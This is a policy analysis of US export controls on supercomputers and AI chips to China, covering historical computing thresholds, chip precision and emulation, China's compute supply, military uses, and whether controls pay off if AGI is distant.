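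The Cox committee judged that China had been using fast computers for nuclear weapons work. It estimated that China might have received about 600 American machines since 1996, and warned that Chinese users were linking small computers to get the power of larger ones. It wanted yearly threat assessments and inspections that China could not obstruct. However, the committee admitted there was little information about how China used the computers, so it based its judgment partly on what would have been useful to Chinese weapons designers. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) criticized the committee's evidence on other subjects, including nuclear espionage, in *The Cox Committee Report*.

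The Clinton administration agreed that China needed better inspections. But in July 1999, two months after the report came out, it announced higher thresholds.

### Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's test

The thresholds of 1996 drew on a study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed a test for any control on computers. Three things have to be true:

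1. Some problems of great importance to national security require a powerful computer, and a weaker one can't solve them or can only do so badly.
2. Some hostile countries have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
3. Governments can actually control the sale of such computers.

The first and third conditions set limits on a sensible threshold. It has to be higher than the power of the best computer that anyone can obtain despite the rules, since officials can't control access to computers below that level, and lower than the power that the important problems need. If the best obtainable computer is more powerful than those problems require, no threshold can work.

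Goodman and colleagues estimated that, in mid-1995, governments could no longer control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000, so a threshold in the narrow gap between 5,000 and 7,000 made sense. But they expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, when it would exceed the starting points of both groups.

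Their findings about the traditional reasons for controls were more surprising. Designers of the first atomic bombs used mechanical calculators, and a personal computer was more than enough to repeat their work. More advanced weapons required computers of at least 1,500 MTOPS, whose spread could already not be controlled. They also required test data, which no computer could supply. Only maintaining confidence in old warheads without testing required the most powerful machines available.

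Codebreaking no longer required a supercomputer, because many small computers could each try a share of the keys. Lockheed had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-MTOPS mainframe, and its scientists thought that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. The F-22 fighter was much harder to design and did need a supercomputer, but the Cray that Lockheed used had only 958 MTOPS. For a country trying to copy a stealth aircraft, advanced materials were a bigger obstacle than computing.

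The study took about three months, and the researchers admitted that they had interviewed the people behind only a small fraction of roughly 700 military applications. The Cox committee complained that the study offered no real evidence for calling computers "uncontrollable" and did not assess what particular countries could do with them. Both criticisms are fair, but the forecast turned out to be right and, if anything, too cautious.

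In 1992 the government defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS. The licensing threshold for civilian buyers in China rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999 and 28,000 in August 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had already reached about 70,000 by linking ordinary computers, and it called the control system "ineffective." The threshold rose again to 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, the power of a popular type of server with 32 processors. By 2004 a new desktop computer had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many office workers had a machine that would have needed a license for China in 1996.

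Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and some calculations ran badly on them because the processors had to exchange data constantly. CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up study from Stanford, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to find a use that strongly met all three conditions.

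AI chips meet the third condition better than the computers of the 1990s did, because few companies can make them and a country can't build the equivalent from office computers. Smugglers get some into China, but that is harder than buying chips was in the 1990s, when ordinary shops sold them. For weapons simulation, the first condition is now harder to meet than the third.

### From American processors to Chinese ones

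As limits on computer speed became less effective, the US government relied more on lists of forbidden buyers. In February 2015 it put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, along with supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, according to the Federal Register (2015). The university had used American processors in supercomputers that officials believed supported nuclear weapons work.

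China was already developing its own processors, and the listing gave it another reason to use them. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new Chinese machine built without American processors, topped the world ranking of supercomputers. Five years later a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for work on the machine's much faster successor.

Commerce then targeted the organizations that built these systems. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (Federal Register, 2019) named Sugon, the company behind the Urumqi surveillance center, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, owned by a PLA research institute. In April 2021 Commerce added four more supercomputing centers and three organizations that design chips (Federal Register, 2021). It said that all seven had been "involved with building supercomputers used by China's military actors"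 (Shepardson, 2021, *U.S. adds Chinese supercomputing entities to economic blacklist*). By listing chip designers, the United States was trying to obstruct the supply of Chinese processors as well as American ones.

Listing a buyer doesn't always stop it from getting chips. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, has been on the Entity List since 1997. In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that it had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. Many went to a laboratory that studies fluid flow, a field that includes modeling nuclear explosions. The chips were widely available, found in personal computers and data centers, and the academy got them from resellers in China. These purchases are the best public evidence that Chinese weapons scientists want American hardware, but they are a weak argument for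 limiting the most powerful AI chips, because such a limit would not have covered most of what the academy bought.

The October 2022 rule added a restriction based on the finished machine. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 65 feet long, 64 feet wide and 10 feet high. An exporter needs a license for even many ordinary chips and computers if it knows they are for such a machine in China.

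About 1,500 H200s would reach the 64-bit limit, and they would fit easily in the space allowed. The H20 is so slow at 64-bit arithmetic that reaching the same limit would take 100,000 chips, but about 4,500 would reach the 32-bit limit. The definition therefore covers large AI clusters even if nobody uses them for physics.

### Why the length of a number matters

A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, a 16-bit number holds about three, and an 8-bit number in the format AI chips commonly use holds only about one. Lower precision matters in a simulation because each step starts from the previous result, so rounding errors can build up.

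In the most common 16-bit format, for example, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050. If a program adds 0.5 to 2,048, the result rounds back to 2,048. After a thousand such additions the program still has 2,048, when the answer should be 2,548. A physicist could not accept an error like that in a calculation of pressure. AI training tolerates much less precise arithmetic because it only has to move a model's weights in roughly the right direction.

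Chip designers have to divide a limited area of silicon between the two kinds of arithmetic. Nvidia's data sheets and, for the H20, widely reported specifications show the effect. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second and exclude any gain from skipping zeros.

| Chip | 64-bit speed | 8-bit speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1 | 296 | about 2,400 |
| H200 | 67 | 1,979 | about 15,800 |
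| B200 (Blackwell) | 37 | 4,500 | about 36,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | about 1.2 | 4,500 | about 54,000 |

The B300 is the fastest chip for AI but almost the slowest at 64-bit arithmetic. It has more than three times the TPP of the H200 and less than a fiftieth of its 64-bit speed. Under the January 2026 rule, Commerce will consider licenses for the H200 but not the B300, which is the reverse of what a rule meant to hinder traditional weapons simulation would do.

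TPP also undervalues a chip built purely for physics. One that matched the H200's 64-bit speed and did nothing else would have a TPP of 67 × 64 = 4,288, below the 4,800 at which the strictest category covers every data center chip. A measure better suited to simulation has existed since 2005. That December, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

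### Getting precision from imprecise hardware

Programmers can partly make up for slow 64-bit hardware. In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and his colleagues published a way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) accurately with low-precision operations. The idea resembles long multiplication. To multiply 4,711 by 2,305 with a calculator that can only multiply two-digit numbers, split them into 47 and 11, and 23 and 05:

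- 47 × 23 = 1,081, which counts ten-thousands
- 47 × 5 + 11 × 23 = 488, which counts hundreds
- 11 × 5 = 55, which counts ones

Adding 10,810,000, 48,800 and 55 gives 10,858,855, the exact answer. A computer can do the same with binary digits. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, which fit into eight slices of seven bits each. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of another would take 64 rounds, but the program can skip the combinations too small to affect the result, leaving 36.

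A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of slices. The program turns the matrices into whole numbers and multiplies them several times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a different small number. It then works out the full answer from the remainders. Reaching 64-bit precision takes roughly 15 of these multiplications.

Dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by 15 gives an upper limit on the method's speed, because splitting the numbers and assembling the answer also take time. The limit is about 20 trillion operations per second for the H20, compared with 1 trillion on its 64-bit circuits. It is about 130 trillion for the H200, twice the speed of that chip's 64-bit circuits, and 300 trillion for the B200, eight times the speed of its 64-bit circuits.

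*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) reports that these methods have already beaten the built-in 64-bit hardware on chips with fast 8-bit integer circuits. It also shows how to do without 64-bit circuits entirely, and tests the approach on an Nvidia RTX card.

Nvidia has since reduced integer speed in Blackwell Ultra and in its next generation, Rubin, so the original form of Ozaki II would run slowly on both. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) adapts the method to the 8-bit floating-point circuits that these chips keep. The adapted version needs more rounds because 8-bit floating-point numbers hold fewer significant digits than 8-bit integers. By August 2026, *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* had extended the approach to 4-bit circuits.

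These methods weaken the claim that AI chips are useless for physics, but they speed up only the multiplication of full matrices. Many simulations spend most of their time on matrices that are almost all zeros, because each cell affects only its neighbors. For each nonzero number, the chip typically fetches 12 bytes from memory, 8 for the number and 4 for its position, and performs only two operations.

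The H20's memory supplies about 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough for about 0.67 trillion operations per second, which even its slow 64-bit circuits can handle. The H200's memory supplies 4,800 gigabytes per second, enough for 0.8 trillion. On this kind of work, an H200 would be only about 20 percent faster than an H20, although it has 67 times the 64-bit speed. Emulation would not help either chip, because memory speed would limit both.

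### How well an AI limit fits the purpose

The weapons-simulation argument has weakened since the 1990s because so much computing power is now easy to get. The Cox committee thought China would need at least a million MTOPS, or a trillion operations per second, for complete three-dimensional models of its warheads. That was about a hundred times the power of the best American computer China had been able to buy. A single H20 can now do roughly a trillion 64-bit operations per second, and so can some gaming cards.

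Supporters of controls can reply that weapons laboratories always find a use for more computing power. The United States built El Capitan, a supercomputer that can perform more than 1.7 quintillion 64-bit operations per second, mainly to maintain its own nuclear weapons. China has fewer test results and is enlarging its arsenal, so it might want a similar machine. Matching El Capitan would take at least 26,000 H200 chips. If this is the concern, it is a good reason not to sell H200s to anyone who might pass them to a weapons laboratory.

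But China can build very large supercomputers with its own processors, and it has strong reasons to do so for secret nuclear work. American chips might make such a machine cheaper or more efficient. The first condition of Goodman and colleagues requires that a lack of these chips prevent Chinese weapons designers from doing something important, and there is no public evidence that it does.

A TPP limit would still do some good. It restricts the H200, which is excellent at 64-bit arithmetic, and caps how fast any chip can emulate that arithmetic. The cap will matter more if Nvidia keeps reducing its 64-bit circuits and physicists have to rely on emulation. But these benefits are mostly a side effect of a limit designed for AI, and they would not justify the lost sales by themselves.

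A lawmaker mainly concerned about Chinese warheads would do better to limit chips' 64-bit speed and memory bandwidth directly, enforce the 2022 rule on supercomputers and pursue the resellers that supply the weapons laboratory. Limits on chipmaking equipment, like those in the MATCH Act, would also work better than a lower TPP threshold, because China's largest supercomputers now run on Chinese processors.

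## Whether limiting the total number of chips limits military uses

Most of the military and police uses documented in public records need a few thousand AI chips or fewer, and China has access to millions. Because the PLA gets priority, a limit on China's total supply affects it only if the limit is so severe that even top-priority buyers can't get enough chips.

Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a military think tank in Beijing, made an early version of this objection in SCMP's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*. He said that the PLA's weapons run mostly on ordinary chips from much older production lines and don't need Nvidia's A100 or H100. He acknowledged that the military also wants supercomputers and large language models, which are harder cases for his argument.

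### What China has and what each use needs

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the country's supply from four sources, in H100-equivalents:

- Legal imports: about 460,000
- Smuggled chips: about 452,000
- Chinese-designed chips: about 904,000
- Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad: about 1,026,000

The estimated total is 2.8 million chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts, and the figure for rented chips is the least reliable. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates the total from the work the chips do and reaches the same number. The match offers limited reassurance because it depends on a guess that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. A guess of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

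The supply has grown since then. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors tighter controls, expects it to reach 4.6 million by the end of 2026, with 24% rented and 22% smuggled, the Korean journalist 정 reported in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (2026). The table uses ChinaTalk's lower total, which makes the controls look more effective than they would against today's supply.

Most of the needs in the table come from the earlier estimates for each use. The figure for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, is based on each agent writing 50 word fragments a second continuously. ChinaTalk estimates that one H100-equivalent can produce about 800,000 fragments an hour, so one chip could serve four or five agents. The last row is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power.

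| Use | H100-equivalents | Share of all sources (2.8 million) | Share of Chinese-designed chips (904,000) | Share after a 90% cut (280,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to find ships in images | 8 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Running DeepSeek for a large headquarters | 300 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 in two months | 1,900 | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Answering questions about live video in one Shanghai district | 8,200 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3% |
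| Matching El Capitan, the US nuclear weapons supercomputer | 26,000 | 0.9% | 3% | 9% |
| Running a million AI agents | 225,000 | 8% | 25% | 80% |
| Central face recognition on 600 million cameras | 600,000 | 21% | 66% | impossible |
| Matching OpenAI | 1.7 million | 61% | impossible | impossible |

No export rule could leave China with only Chinese-designed chips, because that would mean removing every American chip already in its data centers. Even if that happened, a weapons laboratory with first call on the remaining chips could build a supercomputer like El Capitan with 3% of them. After a 90% cut, it would still need less than a tenth of the remaining chips. Such a cut would limit uses that need hundreds of thousands of chips. Running a million AI agents would take most of what was left, and there would not be enough chips for the national camera network.

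The small uses depend little on American supply, as one Huawei data center shows. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia runs about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The true figure could be as low as 36,000, which would still be enough for any one of the first five uses in the table. Hawks often point out, correctly, that Huawei is far behind Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect it to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, but that is still a lot for an army that orders only dozens of chips at a time.

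Secret programs could need more. ChinaTalk estimates that government surveillance, military-related work and industrial AI together use about 45,000 H100-equivalents at a time, which would require about 82,000 installed chips, roughly the capacity of the Inner Mongolia site. The author says he is least confident in this number because military use leaves almost no public trace.

### Three replies from the hawks

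One reply is that giving the PLA priority takes chips from civilian users such as Alibaba or hospitals, because China has a shortage. Chinese companies will supply about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, a million of them made abroad, while buyers want more than 5 million, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). The hawkish think tank FDD (2025) adds that weaker Chinese chips make every result more expensive, because users need more chips, more electricity and larger buildings. On Cottier and Bye's figures, it takes more than three of Huawei's 910C chips to match one Nvidia B300.

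Having to divert chips from other uses would deter Beijing more from large military uses than from small ones. A government that wants better warheads won't give them up to save 3% of its domestic chips. Running a million agents would be a harder choice, because they would need nearly as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates all of China's chatbots, business software and other AI services use at any one time.

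The second reply is that nobody can separate military users from other users. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* argues that blocking sales to the whole country was overdue, because American companies obeyed the older ban on military sales but resellers inside China reliably got the chips to the military. According to The Wire China, a company called Sitonholy won a contract in 2022 to supply processors to a PLA cyber unit while it was an "elite partner" of Nvidia. The Commerce Department didn't sanction it until 2024. In another case, a PLA unit ordered four Nvidia workstations as part of a contract to construct a building.

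This is a good argument against relying on lists of forbidden buyers, but small military orders can slip past a countrywide limit too.

The last reply is that small denials add up. FDD (2026) says that firms in China's defense industry had gained access to far more computing power than they could have bought at home. If controls made a thousand military laboratories wait six months for a server, the delays would total 500 laboratory-years, even though each order was tiny. The Cold War offers some support for this reply. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it. But a laboratory that can't get an H100 uses a Huawei chip or a gaming card instead, so it loses only the difference between the two. Nobody has measured this loss. The reply also supports pursuing resellers at least as much as it supports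 limiting the national total.

### Three claims that people run together

Hawks often move from particular military users to China's total computing power without explaining how the two connect. In FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), a witness before the House Foreign Affairs Committee said H200 sales would help China with nuclear weapons, electronic warfare, drones and much else. Most of the testimony then was about the national gap in computing power. The witness also said AI would determine who leads in virtually all other technologies. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar had told Commerce a month earlier that China was far behind, especially in aggregate computing power.

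At least three separate claims are involved:

- **(a) Particular users.** The United States should deny its chips to Chinese military users, because the chips help them directly.
- **(b) Total computing power.** Even without AGI, a country's military strength depends on large totals of computing power, which it needs to train the best models, use them in cyber operations and run AI agents in great numbers.
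- **(c) First to AGI.** Whoever reaches AGI first gains a decisive advantage, so anything that speeds China up is dangerous.

They support different controls.

| Control | (a) Particular users | (b) Total computing power | (c) First to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, action against resellers, promises about the buyer | Yes | Barely | Barely |
| Limits on 64-bit speed | Yes, for weapons laboratories | No | No |
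| Location checks on exported chips | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on Blackwell sales | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| The SCALE Act's 5 percent limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Weakly | Yes | Mainly if AGI is some years away |
| The GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal | No | Only in a shortage | Only in a shortage |

Someone who believes that total computing power matters and someone who believes in a race to AGI would vote for nearly the same bills, but they would disagree about how much in chip sales to give up. If AGI will decide everything, almost any loss of sales is acceptable, while a more ordinary military advantage has to be worth what it costs.

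Some supporters of broad limits base their argument on AGI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as aimed at advanced AI rather than chips as such, and notes that training one leading model took about 25,000 chips in 2023 and could take millions by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) frames the disagreement around AI that builds its own successors without human help. Such AI might give the leader a decisive advantage, as Anthropic and many hawks believe, or its effects might arrive gradually. If they arrive gradually, computing power would still matter, but as one part of military strength among others, which makes (b) the claim to test.

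### Does more computing power produce better models?

The argument depends first on more chips leading to better models. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says that leading AI "increasingly rewards scale" because more chips allow larger models and more experiments. FDD quotes Chinese developers making similar points. Tencent's chief scientist called production capacity the main bottleneck, and Zhipu's thought the gap with the United States might be widening.

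The rule on rented chips that took effect in November 2026 is a rough test. 정 reports that Zhipu had trouble with GLM-5.5, a new model it had planned to release that month. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses its overseas chips entirely. Companies have reasons to blame delays on Washington, and a few weeks is too short to prove much. Still, these reports are fairly direct evidence that total supply affects the pace of Chinese AI.

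The best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones, although American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for training, according to the IFP study summarized in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). This small gap is the best evidence against a strong link between the total number of chips and military uses.

A simple calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a quarter each year, and that China's own supply doubles each year. Its position then improves eightfold a year, and making up a sixteenfold shortfall takes 16 months:

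8^(16/12) = 16

The actual lag is less than half that. Either methods improve much faster than this, or Chinese developers have other help.

### Distillation, cheaper methods and open weights

One kind of help is distillation, in which engineers train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. This saves some of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. IFP considers distillation a key reason for the small gap. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, also credits their talent and use of loopholes. Kyle Chan testified to the Select Committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

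Distillation also doesn't remove the need for chips, because somebody still has to train the weaker model. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale and of training its own model, Kimi K3, on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If both accusations are true, Moonshot combined distillation with some of the best American hardware. China has rejected such accusations.

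Methods that need less computing power are a more complete substitute for chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better use of memory and to synthetic data (computer-generated training examples), rather than to the most advanced chips. It accepts that controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. But American developers can adopt the same methods and apply them to far more chips, so the methods let China reach any given level of ability sooner without necessarily closing the gap with the United States.

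Whether having a better AI model protects the United States depends on the task. Once a cheap model is good enough to translate intercepted messages, a better American model doesn't make the PLA's translations any worse. But cyber operations are a contest, so if American defenders have the better model first, they can find and repair flaws before a Chinese unit has a model that can exploit them.

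Open-weight models further weaken the link between the total number of chips and military uses. Since the PLA can use published models, a limit on total computing power denies it only the difference in capability between the best model it can download and the best one Chinese companies could otherwise have built.

### Does a better model make an army stronger?

Cyber operations provide the best evidence from 2026 that a leading model can matter militarily without being AGI. JPMorganChase reports that Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities that the best human experts and earlier AI systems had missed, and says this ability could widen gaps between countries "overnight". The US government took this ability seriously enough to temporarily restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the American Action Forum. JPMorganChase also expects China to develop comparable technology.

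The advantage from broad controls is therefore mainly time, and the figures above allow a rough estimate of how much. A sixteenfold gap is four doublings. If each adds the same delay, a lag of six and a half months is about 1.6 months per doubling. The slower rate of catching up in the earlier calculation gives four months per doubling.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and rented chips, and an end to H200 licenses, would double the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. That would set Chinese models back by roughly two to four months. Large legal sales would matter more. IFP estimated that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China if there were no exports or smuggling, but less than 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A. That difference is about three doublings, which would amount to a delay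 of between 5 and 12 months. These figures are crude, and Moonshot's forecast suggests a larger effect.

Running agents in great numbers depends more directly on total chip supply. A military that downloads a model doesn't have to train it, but it still needs chips to run a million copies. If a new method cut the computation per agent to a tenth, a million agents would need only 22,500 chips, though a country with ten times as many chips could still run ten times as many agents. A limit on the national total would constrain this use the most, but this is also the use with the least evidence of a military need. The PLA's known orders are mostly small, and nobody has shown that it is building an army of agents, though that is a reasonable forecast about cyberwarfare.

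Training and running models also call for different controls. People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese companies train their models in Southeast Asia and run them at home. A company can train a model in Malaysia, then copy the file to China and keep it there. The PLA could hardly run a wartime cyber campaign on chips rented in Malaysia, because their owner could switch them off. Limits on renting therefore slow the development of better models, but the number of copies China could run in a war depends on limits on chip sales and smuggling.

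## Whether a computing lead is worth having if AGI is far off

Chip controls might delay Chinese AI models by several months, but they could help China in the long run. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which then has more money and experience to put into its next chip. The delay would be worth helping Huawei if something decisive happens soon, so critics call the controls a bet on short timelines.

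### Who calls the controls a bet

Brookings makes this argument most directly. It attributes the 2023 rules and the AI Diffusion Rule to a belief that briefly delaying China would let American companies reach superintelligence first. Without that prospect, it says, strict controls mainly leave the high end of the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI*, written soon after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, also describes the strategy as a "bet on AGI." The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* emphasizes that the controls gained time but later encouraged a Chinese technology industry that doesn't need the West.

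In February 2026 Brookings also claimed that AI progress had stalled, which models such as Anthropic's Mythos have since disproved. But the main argument is about what follows if AGI is far off, so it still applies for anyone who thinks it is.

The bet may describe some officials' thinking better than others'. Brookings quotes the historian Chris Miller, who says "the real cause" of the 2022 controls was a conclusion at the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Someone can believe this without expecting AGI.

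### A model of the trade

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that allowing sales would immediately multiply China's computing power by m. Suppose also that keeping the controls would make China's later growth faster, raising the annual rate from g to g + h, because Huawei would get the customers that Nvidia lost. If China has C today, then after t years it has:

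With sales: m × C × e^(gt)

With controls: C × e^((g + h)t)

China has more under sales at first and more under controls later. The two amounts are equal when e^(hT) = m, which gives the crossover time:

T = ln(m) / h

The ordinary growth rate, g, cancels out. With m = 3 and h = 0.2 a year, T is 1.10 / 0.2, or about 5.5 years. An h of 0.2 means the controls multiply China's computing power by an extra factor of 1.22 each year.

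| Years from now | China's computing power under controls, as a share of what it would have with sales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 5.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 165% |
| 10 | 246% |

Controls are the better choice if AGI arrives in three years and decides everything, because they would leave China with 61% of the computing power it would have had with chip sales. But if the critical moment is ten years away, controls are the worse choice, because by then China would have about two and a half times as much computing power as it would have had with sales.

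The answer is less obvious if no single year matters most, as in a long military rivalry. If every year counts equally and each doubling of China's computing power is equally harmful, the gains and losses from controls cancel over 11 years, or twice T. During that time, China's computing power goes from a third of what sales would have given it to three times as much as sales would have. Controls are better over any shorter period and worse over any longer one.

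Someone who gives less weight to distant years, perhaps because they are hard to plan for, will favor controls even when judging them over a longer period. If that weight falls by a sixth or more each year, controls are better over any period.

The model treats sales as a single delivery, although Nvidia would presumably sell more chips every year. It also assumes the extra growth continues forever, although Huawei can learn only so much from extra customers. Both simplifications make the crossover come too early. On the other side, the model leaves out the chips that a stronger Huawei could sell to other countries.

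### How much would imports add?

The most detailed estimate of the effect of large sales is in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, since the two chips have the same 8-bit speed. The IFP study put China's total at about 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so three million more would make m 7.6 / 4.6, or about 1.65. For m to reach 3, the controls would also have to eliminate every smuggled and rented chip, leaving China with about 2.5 million. The United States can't recover chips that are already in Chinese data centers, so 3 is near the top of the plausible range.

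Allowing sales had only a tiny effect in 2026 because Chinese companies bought so few H200s. McGuire had thought that Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, but few orders came even after the United States offered the H200.

Chinese companies do want the hardware. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, roughly the power needed to run a million H100s. The weak H200 sales are therefore more likely due to Beijing's preference for domestic chips than to a lack of demand, and m could rise quickly if Beijing changed its mind.

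Moonshot forecast that losing its overseas chips would at least double the time between its major models. If that time is inversely proportional to computing power, the overseas chips at least double Moonshot's computing power. This gives a rough idea of m for a single company.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the forecast to anonymous sources. The forecast comes from an affected company and assumes a complete cutoff, which the November 2026 rule doesn't impose.

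The same report is weaker evidence that chip controls delayed Zhipu's GLM-5.5, because one source blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. That source also said the chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, a new design that lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, the shortage is also pushing Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, another way controls could speed up China's later progress.

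### Huawei's output and its limits

Moolenaar has made the strongest political case that China can't soon replace American chips. In his December 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, he credited the export controls with keeping China far behind in computing power. He cited evidence that Huawei's flagship chip, the 910C, came from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. China would now have to make the 910C itself, and he doubted it could do so "at scale, or even at all."

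Epoch AI's newest estimates mostly support him. When engineers took apart a Huawei 910C, they found processing silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

But Huawei has partly worked around the shortage. Half of this year's chips are a new model, the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. The 950 series also uses smaller pieces of silicon than the 910C, so a defect ruins less of each wafer. Moolenaar may have been right about the 910C, but Huawei increased its output anyway.

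Forecasts of Chinese production have also been too low. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire assumed Huawei would make 400,000, with 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive case. Epoch now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000. Stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts explain some of the difference, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. McGuire was still right about the size of the gap, because even 800,000 chips would have given Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing output.

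Huawei is bringing its chip launches forward, but its production remains slow. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company moved up the training version of its next chip by nine months, while admitting that supply fell short of demand. Huawei now plans to launch that version in the first quarter of 2027 and a second version in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor. TSMC takes about three months for similar chips.

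These figures show how quickly Chinese production is growing under the controls. None of them measures h, because nobody can observe how quickly production would have grown without the controls.

### What Beijing does when the rules loosen

Beijing's behavior is an indirect test of whether American controls were the main reason for China's drive to replace foreign chips. If they were, that drive should have weakened when Washington loosened the controls.

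China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, as Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* points out. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025, Chinese authorities told technology companies to halt their H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. By the time Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

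The controls may still have changed what Chinese companies did. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency, but companies kept buying from Nvidia. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, which gave no source for its numbers, put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025 and 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from 20.3% to 28%. It also said Chinese buyers now care more about reliable supply than about having the best chip.

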